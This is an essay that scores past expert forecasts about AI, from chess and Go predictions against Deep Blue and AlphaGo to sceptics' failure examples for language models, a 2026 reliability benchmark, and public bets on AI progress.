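In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No". Programs might one day beat everyone, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. He gave some argument for this but labelled it "Speculation". The forecast still dismissed specialised chess programs with no time limit, and IBM's Deep Blue refuted it. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher,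 Bach*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, was written after Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. It pointed out that Deep Blue could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" It also argued that Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the moves to find the machine's weaknesses. In 1997 that was no longer enough, and Deep Blue won the rematch.

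Kasparov made three conflicting forecasts in under two years. At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, someone asked him whether a computer would be able to defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and he offered his advice to any grandmaster who was having difficulties, as Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. Their machine, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. In a 1989 interview with the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*, quoted by the chess historian Edward Winter in *Kasparov Interviews*, Kasparov said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He was more careful in October 1989, when he had just beaten Deep Thought. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champion Kasparov Crushes Harvard, 8-0* (1989), he expected to outwit computers "for at least another 10 years" because they can only follow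 their programming, while humans can "create something new".

Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match, but Kasparov won the match 4–2, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ on 11 May 1997. All three forecasts were wrong, though the last was off by only about two and a half years.

People who built chess programs disagreed too. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, even though the chess master David Levy had already lost a game to a program. At a computer chess tournament a couple of years earlier, participants' guesses for when a program would become champion had ranged from five years to never, and the most common guess was around 2000. The programmers Dan and Kathe Spracklen said fifteen years, which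 was almost exactly right.

The builders' advantage over the champion was a measurement. Since the 1970s they had known that each extra ply of search (one more move by one player) added about 200 points to a program's rating, so faster chips made stronger programs even if nobody understood chess better. But this evidence also made them too optimistic. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues expected Deep Thought's successor to play its first game in 1992, examining about a billion positions a second, and thought that this speed alone might make it stronger than any human in history. Deep Blue's victory came five years after that date, and it examined about 200 million positions a second.

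Kasparov knew as well as anyone how humans win at chess, and he seems to have assumed that a machine would need the same abilities. He later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that people had hoped for a computer with human creativity and intuition but got one that "played like a machine".

### Why Go looked out of reach

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, a New York Times reporter asked Go players and programmers whether their game would be next. In the resulting article, *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), Hut said it "may be a hundred years", or even longer, before a computer wins at Go. He added that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months.

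The article also quotes David Fotland, a computer engineer at Hewlett-Packard and the author of The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the time. "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go," he said, without giving a date. "You have to make a program play smart like a person."

Two technical obstacles lay behind this pessimism. The first was the number of possible moves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. A player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore involves 1.6 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Programs can skip most sequences, because once they find a strong reply to a bad move, they don't need to examine the other replies. Even with this shortcut, about ten thousand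 trillion possibilities would remain when looking 14 moves ahead in Go. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one move at that depth, compared with about five minutes in chess.

The second obstacle is worse, because faster hardware does not remove it. A program that stops searching after 14 moves has to judge who is ahead in the resulting position. In chess, a crude formula does this fairly well: a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, with adjustments for where the pieces stand. In Go, all stones are identical, and their value depends on whether they are "alive" (safe from capture) or "dead", which may become clear only many moves later. One stone can make a player lose a large territory. Strong players sense this from the pattern on the board but can't say exactly how.

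Fotland had tried to write that sense down. His program recognised about 1,100 patterns and used 200 strategic ideas, such as "attack a weak group", to narrow 200 possible moves to between five and ten, but it still played weakly. A foundation in Taiwan had promised $1.4 million for a program that beat a human champion by 2000, and the reporter joked that programmers hoped for an extension of "another century or two". No program had come close to winning the prize when the deadline passed.

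### Forecasts that came closer

Expectations had changed little five years later. In a New York Times article that the chess software company ChessBase reprinted as *Forget chess* (2002), the London programmer Michael Reiss thought it unlikely that a computer would beat a strong player "any time soon", which was correct for more than a decade. The article also said that the only way to write a strong Go program in the long run was "to have it learn from its own mistakes", which nobody yet knew how to do. This remark was better than any of the predicted dates, and it seems to be Fotland's, though the reprint garbles the attribution. Reiss had an idea for a program that would learn from professionals' games, but he dropped it because it would take too much work. ChessBase's editors added in their own comments that they expected brute force to win first, as it had in chess.

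In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the design of Deep Blue's chips, predicted that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion level within ten years using "brute force, basically". One shortcut would have the program stop searching a line if it would still be winning after giving up its turn. Combined with older shortcuts, he calculated, this would cut the effective number of choices per move to about the fourth root of the real number, so 200 would become roughly four. The program could also store and reuse its findings about which stones were alive. Better chips would provide the remaining speed needed, searching more than 100 trillion positions a second. Hsu noted that all the leading Go programmers belittled the brute-force approach.

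Those programmers had by then found something else. Monte Carlo tree search, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, avoids the evaluation problem by playing games to the end, where counting the score is easy. As Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, explain, the program repeats four steps:

1. It follows the tree of moves it has explored so far until it reaches a position at the edge.
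2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It records the win or loss for every position on the path it took, then forgets the random moves.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

The program spends more time on moves that have done well, while still trying some it has hardly tested. The tree therefore grows deep in a few places instead of wide everywhere, which also eases the first obstacle. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 random games is a safer choice than one that won seven of ten.

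Programs improved quickly. Zen rose from 1-dan, a solid amateur rank, in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012 on a popular Go server, according to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion. Wei concluded in *Notch one more for computers* that computers had overtaken humans at Go, but Crazy Stone had started with a four-stone handicap, a large advantage. Random games are a poor guide when a group of stones survives only if its owner finds a precise sequence of replies. By 2014 progress had slowed, and Schaeffer and colleagues rated programs on the full board as strong amateurs and expected machines to match the grand masters "eventually".

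In May 2014 a writer for Wired asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom suggested maybe ten years, but added that he did not like making predictions. Others expected it sooner. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) recalls asking a similar question in early 2015 of Michael Bowling, who had led the team that essentially solved a form of poker. Bowling said five years at most. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey showed that a neural network trained on professionals' games could beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without any search. That month MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that neural networks "look set to thrash the best human Go players", according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

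The table compares forecasts that gave a number of years against the date of AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol, March 2016. Some forecasters had in mind a win over any professional, and others a win over the very best.

| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | Feel for the game | Perhaps 2097 or later |
| Hsu | 2007 | Search shortcuts and chip speeds | By 2017 |
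| Hearn (calculation) | 2008 | Growth in computing power | About 2040 |
| Hearn (intuition) | 2009 | Feel for the field | About 2019 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Trend in programs' strength | 2015 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Feel for the field | About 2024 |
| Bowling | 2015 | Feel for the field | By 2020 |

Brundage cites the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita's nearly correct forecast as support for a general rule that extrapolating a trend beats intuition. The computer scientist Bob Hearn's forecast in *How long until a computer beats a pro* is a counterexample. After a 2008 exhibition game, Hearn reasoned that programs were eight stones behind a professional, and that gaining each stone took four times the computing power, or about four years of hardware progress. That came to 32 years, but ten felt more reasonable to him, and that guess was much closer. Hearn noted that his calculation assumed only hardware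 would improve. Yamashita extrapolated from how well programs had played, which already included the effect of better methods.

### How AlphaGo won

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 between 5 and 9 October 2015, a result Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced in *AlphaGo* the following January. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Schaeffer still expected Lee Sedol, a far stronger player than Fan, to beat AlphaGo, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Brundage, who extrapolated the trend in AlphaGo's strength as it received more hardware, gave the program a very good chance the day before the match began. AlphaGo won 4–1 between 9 and 15 March 2016, losing the fourth game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0, according to Wikipedia's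 *Computer Go*.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, one for each obstacle. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, and its predictions tell the search which few of the 200 moves deserve attention. Roughly, at each step down the tree the program picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* / (1 + *N*),

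where *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the policy network gives it, *N* is the number of times the program has already tried it, and *c* sets the balance between them. A move that looks natural gets an early trial, but as *N* grows its results count for more and its first impression for less.

The value network evaluated positions by estimating the chance of winning from the board alone. To train it, DeepMind first strengthened a copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. This copy then played about 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned from one position in each. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game. Even without the simulated games, AlphaGo was stronger than every earlier program, so the value network had learned the judgement that Fotland could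 not write down and that Monte Carlo search had been designed to do without.

Money and hardware mattered as well. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, and 15 to 20 people worked on the project. Brundage concluded from DeepMind's figures that a version with 48 processors and one graphics chip would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been fair for the small teams that had done nearly all the work until then.

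### Scoring Fotland and Hut

Fotland's claim about method largely held. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and chose them far better. Hsu made the opposite mistake, getting the date right and the technique wrong, although nobody has built the machine he described, so brute force on that scale remains untried. "Utterly worthless" was also too strong if it covers search in general, because Monte Carlo programs reached strong amateur level with very little knowledge of Go, and AlphaGo still depended on searching.

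Fotland's own remedy was less successful. Programs built from hand-written patterns never came close to professional strength, whereas AlphaGo learned its patterns from examples and succeeded. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play and used no human games. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) calls it arguably the strongest player in history. That result fits the 2002 remark about learning from mistakes much better than it fits "play smart like a person".

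Hut's claim was about time, and by his own account it was wrong. But it is a weak example of an expert dismissal. Hut had co-invented a standard computing method for simulating gravity among many bodies, but he did not write Go programs. He also hedged his claim with "may". If he meant even odds of a win within a hundred years, with the same chance each year, he was giving about a 12% chance to a win within the 19 years it took, and events with a 12% chance happen fairly often. None of the Go programmers quoted in the 1997 article gave a date. The reporter wrote in the 2016 Deccan Herald article that Hut's view had been "the prevailing wisdom", but Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought, and suspected that people had picked the quotations to suit the story. Later accounts also disagree about the size of the surprise. Hassabis writes that AlphaGo came a decade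 before many experts thought possible, while the blogger Floris den Hengst puts most experts' estimate at a couple of decades.

Coulom's estimate is a better test of expertise than Hut's, because he had invented the leading method and written one of the best programs, and he was answering a direct question on the subject. He was also cautious, and his estimate was off by eight years, compared with more than eighty for Hut's. Relative to the time each man predicted, however, the errors were almost the same size, because the machine won in less than a fifth of that time in both cases.

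## Failure examples put to language models

A match can settle an argument about Go, but no similar contest exists for using language sensibly. People who doubted language models therefore often cited questions that a model had answered badly, or that they expected it to answer badly. These examples are vivid and anyone can rerun them, but a single bad answer shows only that a particular model failed once on a particular wording.

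Sceptics tend to draw two conclusions from a model's wrong answer. One is that models of this kind will not answer such questions correctly, which can be disproved if later models do. The other is that the model does not understand what it writes. Searle designed his Chinese room to show that good performance could never settle whether a machine understands. The best-known examples usually come with both conclusions, so a scorer has to separate them.

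### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque made the most careful attempt to choose the questions in advance. His Winograd Schema Challenge, published in 2011, uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes it mean the suitcase. Both sentences have the same structure, so grammar can't determine which noun the pronoun refers to.

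The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve by simple word association. A sentence about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it was going so fast" does not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Testers pick one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that guesses, or always chooses the nearer noun, will get about 50% right, compared with about 95% for people.

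Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that it had seemed reasonable to suppose that a program would need a body of common-sense knowledge to succeed. That claim is doubtful, but Levesque did not predict that machines would always fail. In the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences by starting from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Another group reached 90.1% that November.

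Hofstadter had warned of this in a February 2011 email to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas. He expected engineers to find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve the sentences without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, now agree that solving the schemas does not demonstrate common sense. They note that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. They also cite Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who tightened the scoring, corrected for flaws and leaked answers, and found that scores fell significantly.

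The schemas had also stopped being a reason to doubt what language models could do. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) looked for new failures, already confident that the model would do well on the schemas.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. They define form as the observable side of language, such as written text, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

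"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a story to argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It can handle small talk, and when A describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that. But when an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

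Bender and Koller tried the same request on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt produced advice such as strapping the sticks to one's chest and running away. They also prompted GPT-2 five times with "Three plus five equals", and it gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

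That last phrase is an open-ended dismissal with a clear scope, because they define a language model (LM) as any system that learns only by predicting strings of text. GPT-3 had already refuted it when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had reported that May that GPT-3, a much larger model that learned in exactly this way, got every two-digit addition right when the prompt began with worked examples, and about 77% right without any. The 77% is enough to refute the claim about three plus five, even if worked examples provide more than form.

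The bear example is harder to score. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but their developers also train them on human ratings and often on images, and Bender and Koller accept that such additional signals might teach a system some meaning. The chatbots' success therefore does not refute their claim about pure language models.

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, the computational linguist Julian Michael calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". On this reading, the story explains what Bender and Koller mean by understanding, and a helpful reply from the octopus would not prove them wrong. This is fair to their main thesis, but they also made a prediction about performance when they wrote that a system with access only to form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They don't say how sensitive the test must be, so anyone could dismiss a test that a model passes as not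 sensitive enough.

### Grape juice and fried eggs

A month after that conference, Marcus and Davis (2020) published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review, which included short stories that GPT-3 had finished badly. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, it got a table through a doorway by sawing the door in half. It sent a lawyer with stained trousers to court in a bathing suit. A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette ended with someone founding the Cremation Association of North America.

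In "GPT-3, Bloviator", Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", and that more data would make such models more fluent but not trustworthy. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. They stated in their published notes that the prompts were not a representative sample, because they had designed them to be difficult and had left out any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled reasonably. Choosing prompts this way is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how common those weaknesses are.

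Marcus and Davis expected defenders to reply that GPT-3 gets the right answer if the question is put differently. They tried this by framing the juice story as a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", and GPT-3 chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a strong argument about reliability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. With only two options, though, the correct choice could also have been luck.

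Some of the stories soon stopped being examples of failure. In 2022 a newer version of GPT-3 ended the lemonade story with the ash making the drink more bitter and the narrator pouring it out. But Davis easily found new failures in GPT-3 that summer. He described his published results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically", and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one of the stories.

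In June 2022 Hofstadter described in The Economist questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3 (*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*). When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered that they typically eat toast and fruit. When asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", because the model had no idea that it had no idea, and wrote that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes".

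His forecasts were more careful than his description. He accepted that networks combining language with vision, hearing and physical action might eventually recognise absurd questions. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that, saying his record of predicting the future was unimpressive.

Within a month, in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, the programmer Willison (2022) had passed on the simple remedy of telling GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense questions. Davis tried this prompt on new questions. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked for the name of the Prophet Amos's pet lobster. But it failed to answer correctly when asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's license, and it wrongly confirmed a solar eclipse in Buffalo on the day before a real one. So GPT-3 could identify some nonsense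 when told to expect it, though unreliably. Even this partial success is hard to reconcile with its having no concepts at all. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* later noted that the models behind ChatGPT apparently handled Hofstadter's own examples but still frequently made things up.

Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year. In an interview posted on 29 June 2023, he described AI's progress as a collapse of some of his core beliefs, and he thought machines might soon eclipse people. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk*, another LessWrong post, he had been voicing such worries in private since at least 2014. Most of his 2022 article described GPT-3 as it was, so his change of mind doesn't make it a failed forecast. But many readers had taken the article as a verdict on the whole approach, and Hofstadter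 no longer held that view.

### Objects on tables and stubborn John

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simple example in a podcast interview in January 2022. If someone pushes a table, an object lying on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, because everyone knows it, and that a model trained only on text would therefore never learn it, however powerful it became.

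By spring 2023 the models behind ChatGPT answered this question correctly. OpenAI said their main training data ended in September 2021, so the models probably didn't copy the answer from LeCun's later remark. LeCun made much the same mistake as Bar-Hillel, because ordinary writing contains plenty of indirect evidence about moving objects, such as descriptions of waiters carrying trays of glasses.

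LeCun (2026) has since written in the journal Daedalus that he found it surprising that simple prediction "works so well for text". He had spent at least ten years on the same idea for video. He now makes the narrower claim, quoted in the Language Log post *AMI not AGI*, that "just scaling up" language models will not lead to human-level AI. This method-bound dismissal is difficult to test because developers now combine larger models with other kinds of training, and people disagree about what counts as human-level.

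In a March 2023 New York Times article, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, the linguists Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull raised a different objection, that machine learning can describe and predict but not explain. In their example, a person holding an apple can predict that it will fall if released, and can also explain that it would not have fallen without gravity. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT do not propose causes or laws.

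Their linguistic example is the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They wrote that such programs "may well predict, incorrectly" that it means John refuses to talk to other people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Anyone could have tried the sentence on ChatGPT that day, but the article doesn't report a test. Current models interpret it correctly and can explain the difference, and they readily state what would have happened to the apple without gravity. Their success is weak evidence by now, as with Bar-Hillel's pen, because the examples are famous. The prediction was also hedged with "may well", which makes the error less serious.

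They also made a claim that was easier to test, that these programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models on English and on altered versions of it that no human language resembles, for example with the words shuffled or endings placed by counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily. Other researchers have since found cases where models show no such difference, so the question is still open, but the claim of "equal facility" was too strong.

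The table gives a verdict on the part of each claim that concerns performance.

| Example | Claim about performance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Three plus five equals" (2020) | No pure language model can complete it | Refuted |
| Grape juice and other stories (2020) | More data will not make such models trustworthy | Unresolved, since later models are more reliable but also use other training methods |
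| Fried eggs (2022) | GPT-3 cannot recognise nonsense | Partly right about GPT-3; no firm forecast about later models |
| Object on a table (2022) | No model trained only on text will ever learn that it moves | Refuted |
| Stubborn John (2023) | Programs like ChatGPT "may well" misread the sentence | Wrong about later models, but hedged |

### Leaked answers, patched errors and meaning

Sceptics have three main replies when a later model gets an old example right. One is that the answer has leaked into the training data, which is often plausible. Davis put the Winograd schemas on the web years before any model solved them, and articles that quote a model's mistakes usually supply the right answers too. Researchers can check for leaks by using unpublished questions.

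Another reply is that companies fix individual errors. The economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 to explain meaningless correlations, such as one between Donald Trump's tweets and business in North Korea, and it invented reasons. When he asked again, it replied every time that there was no known reason, as he reported in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, which it used to train the newer version. Such training is meant to improve answers generally, but a company could also use it to correct particular embarrassing errors. If companies were only fixing single errors, newer models would fail new questions of the same type as often as before.

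*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark by Google researchers, is the best test of both replies. Between May and July 2026, the researchers wrote new questions that are easy for people. They kept a question only if at least one of several leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and about 80% of the questions remain private. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, so the result does not depend on Google's access to its own questions.

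This is strong evidence that leaks and patches don't explain most of the progress, but it overstates the speed of improvement. A question could qualify because one weak model gave one unlucky answer, and many such questions would have been easy for the best models at the time.

The third reply is that the claim was always about meaning. This is true of Bender and Koller's main thesis, so its verdict should be "not testable" rather than "held". They discuss a possible counterexample themselves. If a program trained only on separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs, translated as well as programs trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest that such a result could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. If that interpretation is allowed, no translation score could count against their thesis.

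Another of Bender and Koller's concessions raises more problems for their thesis. Colleagues had pointed out that the Java programs on GitHub include unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them, but they count the tests as "partial grounding" rather than pure form. Ordinary text contains a lot of similar material, such as sums followed by answers and instructions followed by results. If this counts as grounding, their argument applies to almost no model that anyone has trained.

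### Reliability in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* is also the best current evidence for the sceptics' view, because it measures a problem Marcus and Davis complained about in 2020, that a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same reasoning but have different names, numbers or pictures. Kelly and colleagues asked every model each question six times.

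If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. A family's score is the product of this figure over its four questions, so it estimates the chance of getting 16 out of 16 right. The measure is strict. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers scores 5/15, or one third, on that family.

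The five best models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when they needed only one correct answer out of 16, so they can do nearly all of these kinds of task, but not every time. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from those it sometimes got wrong.

Nobody measured how consistent people are, so the 86% figure doesn't show that the best models are worse than people. On a single try, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, even though the researchers had removed questions that people found hard. If a person's errors were independent, 90.8% per question would give about a 21% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. The same calculation gives about 61% for the best models, but they averaged 86% because their errors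 cluster on particular questions. People's errors probably cluster too, so 21% is probably too low.

The models' mistakes look odd partly because they differ from people's. Across the 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow, whereas people found the visual questions easiest and the logical ones hardest. Extra reasoning also does little for vision. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. Current models also show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer.

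Some errors resemble those the early sceptics described. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise, much as GPT-3 did with the fried eggs. But Bender and Koller, and LeCun, expected models to fail because they had only text, whereas the best models now do worst when given a picture.

This weakness is also shrinking. On the visual families, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 31% in version 5.1 to 62% in version 5.2.

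## Public bets and tests designed to be hard

Someone who quotes a model's bad answers can leave out its good ones. A bet prevents this because both sides write down a task, a deadline and usually a judge before either knows the result, and the side that expects machines to fail can win. A hard benchmark works similarly if its makers, or the experts they consult, say how long they expect it to stay hard.

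The stakes also measure the speaker's confidence. Someone who risks $750 to win $250 should think they have at least a 75% chance of winning, and few remarks in interviews are that precise. But bets are biased evidence, because people bet on the claims they feel surest about and most of the sums below are too small to hurt the loser.

### Levy's chess bet

In 1968 David Levy, then the chess champion of Scotland, won a friendly game against John McCarthy, the Stanford professor who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet him £500 that none would. Four AI researchers eventually bet a total of £1,250 against Levy.

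Levy grew more confident as the deadline approached. In a 1973 statement reproduced on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he wrote that he would clearly win and would still win if the period were ten years longer. He was also tempted to speculate that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in "a science fiction book".

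Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 at an exhibition in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The score was 3½–1½, and he lost one game. In December 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought, which had beaten Bent Larsen the year before. *ComputerChess History* says he played in London and received the machine's moves by telephone from Pittsburgh.

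Levy's dismissal with a fixed deadline proved correct, and the AI researchers had been too optimistic. His claim about a further ten years was probably right too, though only by about a year. His two more distant forecasts were wrong, since Deep Thought was beating grandmasters by the end of the 1980s and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. He had based all of these predictions on the lack of conceptual progress in computer chess, which was a good guide to the next decade but not to the next three, because faster hardware kept making programs stronger without many new concepts.

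### Caplan's midterms

ChatGPT got a D on a labour economics midterm set by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria". In January 2023 he made a $500 bet with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five, with one try at each.

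Caplan sets and marks the exams himself, which gives him a lot of control over the result. Barnett can therefore appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an unfair exam with an older one.

Three months later, OpenAI's newer model GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100. An A required 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years, and that "Base rates have clearly failed me". He suspected at first that his published answers had leaked into the training data, but GPT-4 also got an A on a new exam, scoring 74 out of 90 (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

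He did not concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The bet is formally open until 2029, and AI has earned two A's when it needs five out of six. But by his own account, his forecast about the speed of progress had failed within three months.

Caplan used the outside view, which had worked well for Dreyfus in 1965. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that this method is weak because someone who always predicts "no" will be right about most new technologies but miss every one that matters.

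Barnett had once underestimated AI too. He and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, bet that AI would not pass a set of technical milestones by 2026, and they paid up early. In a comment preserved in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them admitted that they would have expected to lose if they had simply extrapolated past trends.

### Alexander's pictures

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox that was wearing lipstick, it usually put the lipstick on the astronaut. The missing skill is called compositionality, which here means giving each thing in a scene the right properties and relation to the others. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem. A commenter called Vitor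 thought the failure showed that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and wrote that solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning as hard as building a general AI.

They bet $100 on how well AI could draw five scenes, listed in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The scenes included a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would get ten tries at each scene. Alexander would win if the model got every detail right in at least one picture for three of the five scenes. If the bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

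In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory because he thought Google's Imagen had got three scenes right. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had professional raters check the pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet stayed open.

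| Date | Model | Scenes correct out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to another blogger |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

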